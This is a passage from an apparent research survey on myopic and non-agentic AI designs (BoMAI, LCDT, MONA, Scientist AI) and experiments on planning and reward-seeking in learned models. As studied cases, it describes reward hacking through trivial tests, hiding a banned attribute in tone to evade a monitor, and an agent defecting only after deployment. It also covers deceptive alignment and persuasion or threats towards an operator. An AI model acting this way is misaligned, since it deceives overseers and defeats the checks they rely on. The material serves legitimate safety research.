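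Their solution is a prior that favours some programs over others according to how much memory they use. Each program has unlimited memory for the time between episodes but only ℓ cells during one. Its prior weight is proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

A program that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode needs only enough cells to track the room, because it can compute what happens elsewhere after the door opens. A program for the memory-tampering story would have to compute what the operator will do after leaving before the episode ends. If that takes 20 extra cells and β is 1/2, the program starts at a disadvantage of about a million to one. If β is 1/10, the disadvantage is 10²⁰ to one.

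A world-model is "benign" if the thing it treats as reward doesn't depend on outside events that the current episode's actions have caused. The main safety theorem is that

P(from some episode on, BoMAI plans only with benign models) → 1 as β → 0

The proof combines three facts:

- BoMAI's chosen world-model eventually becomes as accurate as one likes about what happens under its own behaviour.
- With a harsh enough memory penalty, BoMAI will very probably stop choosing any model that uses more memory than the true one. Evidence from the real world can keep making a false rival look c times as likely as the truth with a probability of at most 1/c. So if the prior favours the truth by a million to one over all the larger models combined, the chance that they keep overtaking it forever is at most one in a million.
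- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one.

An accurate model that is no larger than the truth must therefore be benign.

The last fact is an assumption, which the paper calls Space Requirements. It is plausible because modelling the room and the outside world should take more memory than modelling the room alone. But an accurate model only has to be right about what actually happens. If BoMAI never tries to tamper with the memory, the model might predict the results of tampering with a crude rule that takes little memory and is never tested. The paper offers some evidence for the assumption from a public leaderboard of game-playing agents, where the better-performing half used more memory in larger environments. Cohen and colleagues present this only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

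The theorem also concerns the long run and gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. There is only an informal argument that it would be safe before then. BoMAI should learn very early that opening the door ends its reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates this many times. It never observes the outside world directly, so it would probably learn this long before it knew enough to make elaborate plans there. An argument that safety is only probable is a rather weak safeguard for a powerful system's first weeks.

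### Persuasion and threats inside the room

The sealed room limits the power that BoMAI has a reason to seek, but the operator is in the room too. BoMAI benefits from anything that leads the operator to enter a high reward, so a wrong answer that convinces the operator earns as much reward as a right one.

Cohen and colleagues reply that this kind of failure leaves people free to try again. If they discover that an answer was faulty, a better-informed team can go back in with a new proposal and ask for the best argument against it. Each round should make them harder to fool. This works for a flawed proof but less well for a flawed reactor design, because people might find the flaw only after they have built the reactor. BoMAI would have had no incentive to cause or prevent an accident.

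BoMAI might also threaten the operator with some disaster outside the room unless it received full reward. The paper gives two reasons not to worry much about this. First, BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. Second, a threat to destroy humanity is probably not the most believable threat it could make. The first reason is stronger, although it assumes that the operator knows which of his later actions would carry out the threat.

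The paper addresses BoMAI's practicality by comparing it with minimax, the standard method of searching every line of play in a game. Nobody can run minimax on a full game of chess, but people understood it before they wrote programs that play well.

### An agent that plans as if it could not influence anyone

Another approach changes how the agent reasons about a causal path, rather than removing the path as a sealed room does. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Evan Hubinger and Adam Shimi wanted a rule that would exclude deception without having to define it, because they doubted that anyone could list every deceptive strategy open to a very capable system. Deceiving people requires influencing them, so they decided to exclude influence on people, a broader category that was easier to specify.

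LCDT stands for "lonely causal decision theory". An ordinary causal reasoner draws a graph of causes and effects and picks the action with the best effects. An LCDT agent first finds every path in the graph from its own decision to another agent's decision, and cuts the last link. It treats its own future decisions as another agent's. For the newspaper's oracle, the graph has two routes from the forecast to the loss:

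forecast → depositors → run → loss

forecast → loss

LCDT cuts the arrow into "depositors":

forecast ✕ depositors → run → loss

forecast → loss

An oracle using LCDT assumes that the depositors react to a fixed guess about what it will do, which it cannot change by choosing differently. If the guess is 0.3, the oracle reports 0.34, which is slightly too low once the newspaper prints it. If the guess is 0.5, the oracle reports 0.5, which is exactly right. Either way, it sees no benefit in announcing 0 or 1, because it doesn't believe an announcement would make the depositors more predictable.

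Hubinger and Shimi don't know how an agent should arrive at this guess. It makes no difference in their test problems. It matters only when the agent and someone it supposedly can't influence both affect the same later quantity, such as the loss on a published forecast. Rubi and Johannes equate LCDT with the consequence-blindness they want from an oracle. They are right to, because a forecast can affect the world only through the agents who read it.

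Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar designs, said that a counterfactual oracle breaks the first link in the same chain, between the answer and the world, while LCDT breaks the last link before a human decision.

In one of the test problems, an agent has to copy a person's choice between two actions over several rounds. Suppose there are five rounds, and a match is worth 1 in each of the first four and 20 in the last. In the last round, the person copies the agent if the agent has failed every earlier round, and otherwise picks at random. An agent that always tries to match expects 4 + 10 = 14, while one that deliberately fails the first four rounds gets 20, so an ordinary causal reasoner fails them. An LCDT agent assumes that its early choices can't affect what the person does in the last round, so it tries to match in every round.

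Another problem models a system that may be waiting until deployment to defect. The agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer watches, or in deployment. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game, while defecting in deployment earns 4. With one stage of each kind, an agent that commits in advance to a single probability of defecting does best with 5/8, for an expected payoff of about 1.56. It will therefore sometimes behave well in training and then defect in deployment. An LCDT agent always defects, because it assumes that nothing it does in training can influence the overseer, so only the deployment payoff counts. Hubinger and Shimi want this result because developers can then see the bad behaviour during training and correct it.

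### What counts as an agent, and what happens to the kite

This greatly limits what an LCDT agent can do. It wouldn't ask someone to open a door, because it doesn't believe asking would make any difference. If its reward is a person's approval, it is indifferent between all its options.

LCDT also needs a graph in which the agents are already marked. If the oracle's model represents depositors as people who decide, LCDT cuts the link. If the model contains only a variable called "withdrawals" that rises when forecasts are alarming, LCDT has no link to cut, and the oracle goes back to announcing 0 or 1. One commenter imagined a system that accepts that it can never influence an agent but still influences people, because it models them as "deterministic biological neural nets". Hubinger and Shimi suggest that a model trained on human writing may learn the concept of an agent anyway, since so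 much of that writing depends on it. They would also train the system to copy the human habit of seeing agents almost everywhere, so that it would tend to err on the side of caution.

Some long-term plans don't require influencing any other agent. An LCDT agent might start building a factory if its fixed prediction of its own future behaviour was that it would keep building. Another commenter described an agent that swaps the wiring of two buttons, so that a person presses the same button as before but gets the result the agent wanted. Shimi answered that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, so an overseer could catch it in training.

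The longest argument was about an LCDT agent that considers burning a kite while someone is flying it. In the agent's model, nothing it does can change what the person decides, and the person was probably going to steer the kite left or right. So the agent has to plan for a world in which the kite has burned up and the person is still flying it. The critic who raised the example concluded that such an agent must either believe that its actions do nothing or plan with a model that contradicts itself.

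Holtman thought the model would still produce an answer, in which the owner goes through the motions of flying a kite that isn't there. He worried that a bad model might lead to bad decisions, but he also thought a carefully chosen flaw could remove a dangerous incentive. Hubinger accepted the incoherence. He thought it appears only when the agent makes a decision, and that the agent's knowledge of the world, which it acquires separately, stays accurate.

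Hubinger asked what harm an agent with such a model would do. The critic answered that it might delete itself to free some disk space, since it assumes that its future self will produce the same output regardless. For an equally small gain, it might do terrible things to people as a side effect. Hubinger replied that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, not necessarily one with good aims. Hubinger added that if the agent is going to delete itself, it will do so in training, and the developers can adjust it until it stops. This helps if the harm is small enough to survive the first time. The critic still didn't see how developers would find a version that behaved well, given how little an LCDT agent cares about its effects on people.

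### Copying someone who plans ahead

Hubinger and Shimi's answer was to use LCDT agents as imitators. An imitator only has to output what another person or system would do, so it doesn't need to influence anyone. A myopic imitator also won't distort its answers to make later ones easier. For example, it wouldn't recommend an unusually simple plan just so that it could more easily predict how people would carry the plan out.

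However, a myopic imitator reproduces whatever foresight its subject has. Suppose a company trains one to write the letters its chief executive would write, and she is three years into a secret plan to take over a rival. The imitator's only objective is to match her next letter. But each letter she would write advances her plan, so the imitator's letters advance the takeover too, and they mislead a regulator if her plan involves doing so.

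Shimi conceded that a simulator may have to think about long-term consequences to predict someone who does. But he distinguished the simulator's goal, which is to predict what she would do next, from her own goal. The simulator adds no deception of its own, and it has no reason to make her more predictable or to conceal how it models her. Researchers who look inside it would therefore not be working against a system that was trying to mislead them, although the regulator would still receive the same letter.

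A commenter on Rubi and Johannes's post raised the more basic objection that people want to imitate a planner because planning is useful, so an imitation without foresight would defeat the purpose. The commenter added that a network trained to copy far-sighted behaviour is unlikely to be myopic, and preferred oracles that extrapolate from the state of the world or predict how a given plan would turn out.

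The safety of an imitator then depends on whom it imitates. Hubinger's candidate was HCH, an idealised procedure in which a person answers a question with the help of many copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies. Having an LCDT agent simulate HCH raises the kite problem again. An accurate simulation would presumably contain parts that count as agents, and an LCDT agent wouldn't believe that it could influence those parts, even to make the simulation more accurate. Hubinger called this a real concern. The agent would try to simulate people without creating any agents inside itself, which might be safer but might be impossible to do efficiently. Shimi was less convinced than Hubinger that HCH would never deceive anyone. Holtman warned that small errors in the model of the person could grow as copies consulted copies.

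## Does short-sighted training produce short-sighted systems?

BoMAI and LCDT agents are myopic because their designers wrote myopia into the equations. Developers can't do that with a neural network, so they can only choose which behavior to reward in training and then test what the network does. Since 2020, several groups have run such tests on systems ranging from a model with one adjustable parameter to language models with 32 billion parameters.

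### Selecting among short-sighted learners

A website that recommends news articles can get better at predicting clicks either by learning what its readers like or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a learner might change its own future inputs in this way even if its training rewarded only the current step.

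In one of their tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so its reward at each step depends on that move and the current one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. A myopic agent should defect, so cooperation is the warning sign, as leaving the button alone was in the previous section.

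The agent had a single adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. When Krueger and colleagues trained it to maximise only the current reward, it almost always learned to defect. They then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner's own training was as myopic as before, but in large populations many learners now cooperated. The method compared learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. On that step, a learner that had cooperated throughout scored 0 and one that had defected throughout scored −0.5, so the method copied the cooperators.

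Cooperation survived even when the method compared learners after every step. Suppose five learners are cooperating and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so the method replaces one of them with a copy of it. On the next step, the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it defected on the previous step. One step later, both earn −0.5, and the method begins replacing them with copies of cooperators.

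Another test is closer to the newspaper's oracle. A predictor forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary training produced honest forecasts, but when predictors were selected from a large population, they often learned to give the false forecast that made their next task easier.

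Krueger and colleagues also found that an agent can learn to cooperate without an outer loop of selection. They used Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a running average of the reward that each action has earned. The agent ignored future rewards but still cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Because it usually repeats its last move, most of its defections follow defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. The averages therefore make defecting look worse than it is. The agent always learned to defect unless the experimenters gave it a particular starting history.

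The proposed remedy, "context swapping", runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. Swapping brought the results of both tests nearly back to those of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners and selection after every step.

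Context swapping did not work in a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article makes the simulated readers more interested in its topic, and readers who like what they see return more often. Selecting among 20 networks for accuracy produced better predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Among networks with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with selection had changed their audience more than equally accurate networks trained without it. Swapping barely affected this. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this case because each copy of the site develops a different audience, so a network that moves between copies faces a different task each time.

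The simulation assumes that articles change readers, so it can't show how much real news sites change theirs. The more general result supports the earlier warning about stop-gradients, that choosing models by their track records can undo a protection built into each model's training.

### Preparing for later words

Developers first train a language model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each prediction has its own loss, which makes the training look myopic. But when a transformer, the usual kind of language model, processes a token, it produces internal results that it can use again at later tokens. Training therefore adjusts the computation at one position partly for the benefit of later ones. If ℓ(j) is the loss at position j and w(i) stands for the network's weights as used at position i, the slope that training follows is the sum of

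∂ℓ(j)/∂w(i) for every i and every j ≥ i

Within a single text, the terms with j greater than i reward the model for useful preparation, though, as Demski argued, supervised learning may ignore how one answer affects the next question.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this matters by keeping only the terms with j = i. They wanted to distinguish "pre-caching", in which a model computes something now only because it will be useful later, from "breadcrumbs", in which the computation that helps with the current token also happens to help later.

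The first experiment used a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position, a small transformer receives a random number x. With probability p it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions, and otherwise it repeats x. The best approach is to calculate each sine as soon as its number arrives, although the result has no use yet. With p = 0.3, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.003 and myopic training 1.03, hardly better than the loss of 1.26 from always answering zero. Even with p = 0.01, when about 90% of the sines are never used, ordinary training reached 0.096 and myopic training 1.10.

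On ordinary English, myopic training raised the loss only slightly. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model given only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues also trained a model that used the ordinary model's stored results but optimised only its current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that the ordinary model loses very little accuracy on the current prediction by computing information for later ones.

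Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, Wu and colleagues started these tests from models that had already undergone ordinary training, so part of the larger gap may come from disrupting what the models had learned.

This preparation is different from steering the text. The training text is fixed, so a model can't make later words easier to predict by distorting its prediction of the current one.

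### Planning a rhyme

When a model writes its own text, its earlier words do affect the later ones. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "like a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal activity that represented "rabbit" before the second line began. When they suppressed it, the model often wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, with different words leading up to it. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work and extends it to other models.

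This evidence came from a few examples in a model that outsiders couldn't inspect, so Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the internal activity at the end of lines that rhyme with, say, "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They multiplied this difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activity at a single token near the end of a new first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as it would normally have rhymed with the first line.

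The words before the rhyme changed too. One model had continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also deleted the first line and the final rhyme, then asked the model to finish the rest. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line already made that rhyme more likely. Steering also worked on questions. When they steered a model towards an answer that begins with a consonant, it used "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

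Studies disagree about whether small models plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, improvises on the same poem task where Claude plans. On programming problems, it switches between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. The disagreement may partly be about how to define planning. Nainani and Watts look for a particular future token that the model has chosen in advance, whereas Maar and colleagues mostly test for a family of rhymes. A model could be planning to rhyme with "light" without having chosen a specific word.

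The evidence on model size is more consistent. Maar and colleagues found weaker planning in smaller models, and they cite *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) as finding the same. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, simple programs that predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal activity. Probes were more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the new line, by 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. A successful probe shows that the model's activity contains information about the rhyme, but not that the model uses it.

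How far ahead a model computes also depends on its task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on one task mainly carried information about the next few tokens. On a task that required more foresight, they carried information about much later tokens, even when their training rewarded only next-token prediction.

These models choose words because of where a sentence is going, as did the people who wrote the training text. A good predictor of poetry has to predict the words that lead up to a rhyme. The models' foresight comes from imitating those writers, as in the previous section's example of the chief executive's letters. The experiments tested whether a model prepares for its own later words. They did not measure whether it chooses words for their effect on readers, as an oracle would if it announced a bank run to make depositors predictable.

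### Approval in place of future reward

Reinforcement learning, unlike training on a fixed text, can teach steering directly. In *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to prevent this without making the model useless at long tasks.

At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

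reward now + expected reward from all later steps

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's opinion:

reward now + approval now

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

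In the Camera Dropbox grid world, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. The agent can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera and then putting both boxes in the hole. If cheating takes 20 extra steps, the agent loses 0.20 in step penalties but earns an extra 1, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours it. Under MONA, the agent still loses 0.01 for each step it spends blocking the camera, and it earns no approval for those steps because the overseer doesn't see how they help. Farquhar and colleagues found that the MONA agent didn't learn to cheat, while an agent that optimised over more steps did.

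They also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks with two steps each. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

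In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it called the same income and expenses a cause for concern. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality, and became much worse when the researchers swapped nationalities. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and swapping nationalities made no difference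 to its accuracy.

Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how far back training applied those rewards to earlier steps. This is good evidence that myopic training can block a scheme that needs two coordinated steps, even when the overseer can't detect it. The tasks were small and the researchers designed them to encourage such schemes, so the results don't show how often the schemes arise in ordinary training.

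### What MONA costs and where it fails

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a brilliant strategy if its overseer can't recognise that the strategy is good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. One of its winning moves looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

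The overseer's estimates don't have to be very good. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in the grid world, the agent could still do well, though it sometimes had to optimise over a few more steps. A longer horizon makes up for errors in the approval but also gives the agent more opportunity to cheat.

Approval also has to stay independent of results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the decision and used the outcome as the approval. The model again learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries, because the copy responded to that signal. Asking a prediction market for approval could fail in the same way. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high.

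MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. An agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, since approval is part of its current reward. The remedy is to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be hard with a very capable system.

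Krueger's outer loop poses a further problem. A developer who trained the programming model both ways and kept the version with the higher measured reward would end up with the one that cheats.

There has been little follow-up work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduces the public grid world and extends it to learned approval, to study how far approval can depend on outcomes. No other group appears to have repeated the language-model experiments.

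### Could a long-term goal survive short-term training?

MONA removes a reward for long-term schemes, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model might pursue such schemes anyway. The usual argument for this concern comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which examines inner optimisers.

Training changes a model according to how its outputs score, whatever reasoning produced them. On varied and difficult tasks, one way to score well is to have a goal and search for actions that achieve it. That goal can differ from the training objective, as long as it leads to high-scoring outputs during training. Suppose a model has a goal that extends beyond the current episode, and it can work out that low scores would lead training to change that goal. It then has a reason to give the best-scoring answers until it can safely stop.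 "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) calls this deceptive alignment. If this model and a truly myopic one give the same answers, they get the same scores, so training on a myopic objective doesn't favor the myopic model.

Myopic training doesn't reward having a long-term goal, so the argument needs some other source for one. The goal could come from text written by people with long-term plans, or from the character that developers try to give a model, which Farquhar and colleagues suggest might lead it to cheat in ways its training never encouraged. Selection among many models could also favour long-term behaviour. However, some researchers argue that such deceptive systems are so rare among possible systems that training is very unlikely to produce one. This argument matters for the safety proof of Scientist AI.

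Krueger's agents gave up immediate reward for later benefits, but they had only one adjustable number and couldn't have contained a plan. They show that a system can behave as if it had a long-term goal without being an inner optimiser. The rhyme experiments are closer to the case the argument describes. They showed that next-token training can produce a representation of a later target that shapes the words leading up to it, so a short-sighted loss doesn't prevent forward-looking computation. But the target lasted for one line, came from the prompt and changed when researchers added a vector. There is no evidence that the model would have tried to protect it.

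MONA's results show that a model may not learn a scheme if training never rewards it, but they don't show what happens to a model that already has a long-term goal. Testing this would require giving a model such a goal, training it myopically, and checking whether the goal had gone or the model had only stopped showing it. Good behaviour in training couldn't settle the question, because it would be expected in either case. Researchers would have to look inside the model. Maar and colleagues looked inside a model too, but they knew they were looking for a rhyme and had a good idea where to find it.

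## How is Scientist AI meant to work?

The language models in these experiments learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes, so they could have picked up long-term goals even from short-sighted training. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to train a predictor that never picks up such goals. His design, Scientist AI, changes both the predictor's training data and what the training rewards.

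### Three versions of the design

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described a system with two parts. A world model would propose theories to explain the data and weight each one by how well it fits and how short it is. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, a theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival has to fit the data about 1,000 times better to get equal weight. An inference machine would then answer questions by averaging over the theories instead of relying on one. Bengio and his co-authors hoped that the system could speed up science, check the actions of other AI systems, and eventually help people build a superintelligence more safely.

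Later in 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues published LawZero's non-technical overview. In June, Bengio and colleagues released the mathematical version, a paper on honesty in a disinterested predictor, which they revised in July. The names of Scientist AI's parts changed during this time.

| | February 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
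|---|---|---|---|
| Part that gives probabilities | Inference machine | Estimator | Predictor |
| Part that proposes explanations | World model | Generator | Explainer |
| Treatment of the system's own influence | Predict as if the system did not exist or had no effect | Ask what would follow from each possible answer | Ask the same, then look for an answer that stays correct once released |

The second row shows a change in role as well as name. The 2025 world model would have weighted its own theories, but the Explainer only suggests statements, and the Predictor judges how likely each one is. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in which a powerful but untrusted prover offers arguments and a more limited, trusted verifier checks them. The Explainer can therefore be creative, and sometimes misleading, as long as the Predictor is neutral.

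### Recording who said what

Suppose a bottled-water company hands out a leaflet claiming that the village well contains arsenic. The villagers don't know whether to believe it.

An ordinary language model would train on the words of the leaflet. Scientist AI would first put all its training text through contextualization, a process that Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, called a "truthification pipeline". The leaflet would become a record like this one:

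*A leaflet that the bottled-water company distributed on 3 May stated that the village well contains arsenic.*

This record is true even if the well is clean. Bengio and colleagues call it a communication act, and it includes the source, the place of publication and the date. Greetings and expressions of taste are recorded the same way. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it is a fact that someone said it. If a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the system learns only that someone wrote them. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection against attacks that hide commands in text, but not against attacks on the contextualization process itself.

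The other kind of record uses "factual syntax", which states something about the world directly. By default, only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the data in this form. If a villager dips a test kit into the well, "the kit turned red" can go in as a fact, but "the well contains arsenic" can't, because someone inferred it from the colour.

This line is hard to draw consistently. In his talk, Bengio classed even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. But the June paper uses "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* does the same with "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Few people would dispute either claim, but neither is a measurement or a proof, so somebody has to decide which parts of science the system should take for granted.

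Recording a false claim as fact could be a serious mistake, because the mathematics treats every factual record as certain. Suppose a laboratory's faulty instrument reads zero for arsenic in a poisoned well. The record "the instrument read zero" does no harm, since the system can later learn that the instrument was broken. But if the record is "the well contains no arsenic", an ideal Bayesian reasoner will remain certain of it whatever else it learns. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors of this kind and recommend checks on the data and more cautious answers.

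### Working out whether the claim is true

The contextualized data now include the leaflet, but not whether the well contains arsenic. Whether it does becomes a latent variable, which nobody has observed but which may explain what people did observe.

Suppose that one well in ten contains arsenic. Half of all bottled-water companies test a well first and print the leaflet only if they find arsenic. The other half print it regardless. In 200 such cases, the 100 companies that test first print 10 leaflets, all of them true. The other 100 print 100 leaflets, of which 10 are true. So 20 of the 110 leaflets are true, and the probability that the village's well contains arsenic is about 0.18.

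Now suppose the company also sells water in the next village and distributes the same leaflet there. A careful company would do this only if both wells contained arsenic, which is true of one pair in a hundred. The company is therefore almost certainly careless, and the probability of arsenic in the first well falls to about 0.11. If the company distributes the leaflet in more villages, the probability approaches 0.10, the figure for a well that nobody has written about.

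A model that imitates text moves in the opposite direction, becoming more likely to continue "The village well contains" with "arsenic" as it trains on more of these leaflets. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. Ordinary training would teach a model to repeat the claim, while contextualized training would mostly teach it about the people making the claim. A good language model may also learn that bottled-water companies are unreliable, because this helps it predict other documents. But its initial training doesn't require it to give a probability that the well contains arsenic.

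Scientist AI's training does require this. Bengio and colleagues stipulate that when someone makes a claim, the Explainer must always include the truth of the claim among the possible reasons. To account for the leaflet, the Predictor therefore has to commit itself on whether the well contains arsenic, and on how likely the leaflet would be in either case. Before it learns of the leaflet, its probabilities should be:

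P(leaflet) = P(arsenic) × P(leaflet | arsenic) + P(clean) × P(leaflet | clean) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

The training program can grade the left-hand side, since the leaflet exists, and use the result to adjust the quantities on the right. Training can therefore change the probability the Predictor assigns to something that no record states. One leaflet can't show which of those quantities was wrong. But the same statement about arsenic also has to fit the colour of the test kit, the local hospital's records and the company's behaviour elsewhere, so a wrong probability for the well should cause errors in other predictions.

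Scientist AI also assigns probabilities to statements about the world rather than strings of words. A language model gives a clumsy sentence a lower probability than a fluent one that means the same thing. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues wanted to separate how likely an event is from how likely someone is to describe it in particular words. This lets the system multiply the probabilities of an argument's steps to find the probability that the whole argument holds.

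### What the Explainer adds

The Explainer is a trained model that suggests which other statements might matter. For the leaflet, it might propose "the company tests wells before it prints leaflets". The Predictor, not the Explainer, assesses whether this is true.

The Predictor can answer a question immediately, which the June paper likens to the fast, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. It can also work through the Explainer's suggestions, as in Kahneman's slower System 2. Given the one leaflet, the probability that the company tests wells is 1/11, and in that case the leaflet must be true. The probability that it doesn't is 10/11, and then the leaflet is no evidence at all, so the chance of arsenic remains 1/10. The average is

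1/11 × 1 + 10/11 × 1/10 = 2/11 ≈ 0.18

A realistic question would have too many possible explanations to list, so the system would take a few sets of statements from the Explainer, have the Predictor fill in which are true, and average the results. Users could see these statements next to the final number and question any that looked wrong.

This only helps if "the well contains arsenic" means the same thing inside the system as it does to the villagers. In the system, words get their meaning from how they fit together across many records, and Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meanings would drift.

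### Releasing or withholding the answer

The Predictor returns 0.18 and does nothing else. A scaffold, which is ordinary program code, controls whether the villagers see the number. It first queries the Predictor for the probability of a harm that people chose in advance, both if the scaffold releases the answer and if it withholds it. If releasing the answer would raise that probability by too much, the scaffold returns a symbol that means "no prediction".

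Suppose the harm is that someone in the village falls seriously ill from bad water this year. The Predictor estimates the chance at 4% if the villagers hear nothing and 3% if they hear the answer, 0.18, because some of them would then get the well tested. The answer doesn't raise the risk, so the scaffold releases it.

In another example, from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to an outcome the designers want to prevent, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

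So the scaffold chooses between outcomes, which the Predictor must never do. Bengio and his colleagues accept this because people write the scaffold's rules and can read them, whereas a preference inside a neural network might go unnoticed.

### When the answer changes the outcome

Unlike the answer about the well, a published forecast of a bank run can change the outcome. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat every released answer as an intervention, which they write as do(answer = q) in a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes.

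A reader who sees that a newspaper has printed 0.9 may conclude that the oracle found something alarming in the bank's accounts. Someone who instead asks what would happen if the number were set to 0.9 learns nothing about the accounts and has to consider only how the depositors would react. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that do(answer = q) change the Predictor's probabilities for future events but not for past ones.

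With the nervous depositors from earlier sections, the Predictor should reply

Q(run | do(answer = q)) = 0.1 + 0.8q

It can work this out for any q without favouring one. The scaffold then looks for an answer that satisfies the consistency condition

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

where y is the statement in question and x is the background information. In other words, the Predictor must still agree with the answer after taking the effect of its release into account. For the bank, only 0.5 meets this condition.

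The scaffold can also query the Predictor for the probability of a bank run if no forecast is released. The Predictor should then output 0.3, which is the answer a counterfactual oracle would give. If the designers count a bank run as a harm, the scaffold compares the odds of a run without a forecast, 3 to 7, with the even odds if it publishes 0.5. Publishing would multiply the odds by about 2.3, so a scaffold that allows at most a doubling would withhold 0.5, the only consistent forecast.

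When several answers are consistent, the scaffold has to choose one. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the answer that commits least about the future. By June, Bengio and colleagues also allowed the scaffold to pick the answer with the lowest predicted harm, provided that the rule is explicit and people audit it. Oesterheld and colleagues described a bank run with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. In that case, the March rule would presumably choose 0.6, the closest to even odds, and the June rule would choose 0.1. The June rule is better for the depositors, but it also means whoever writes the scaffold decides which of the three futures comes about.

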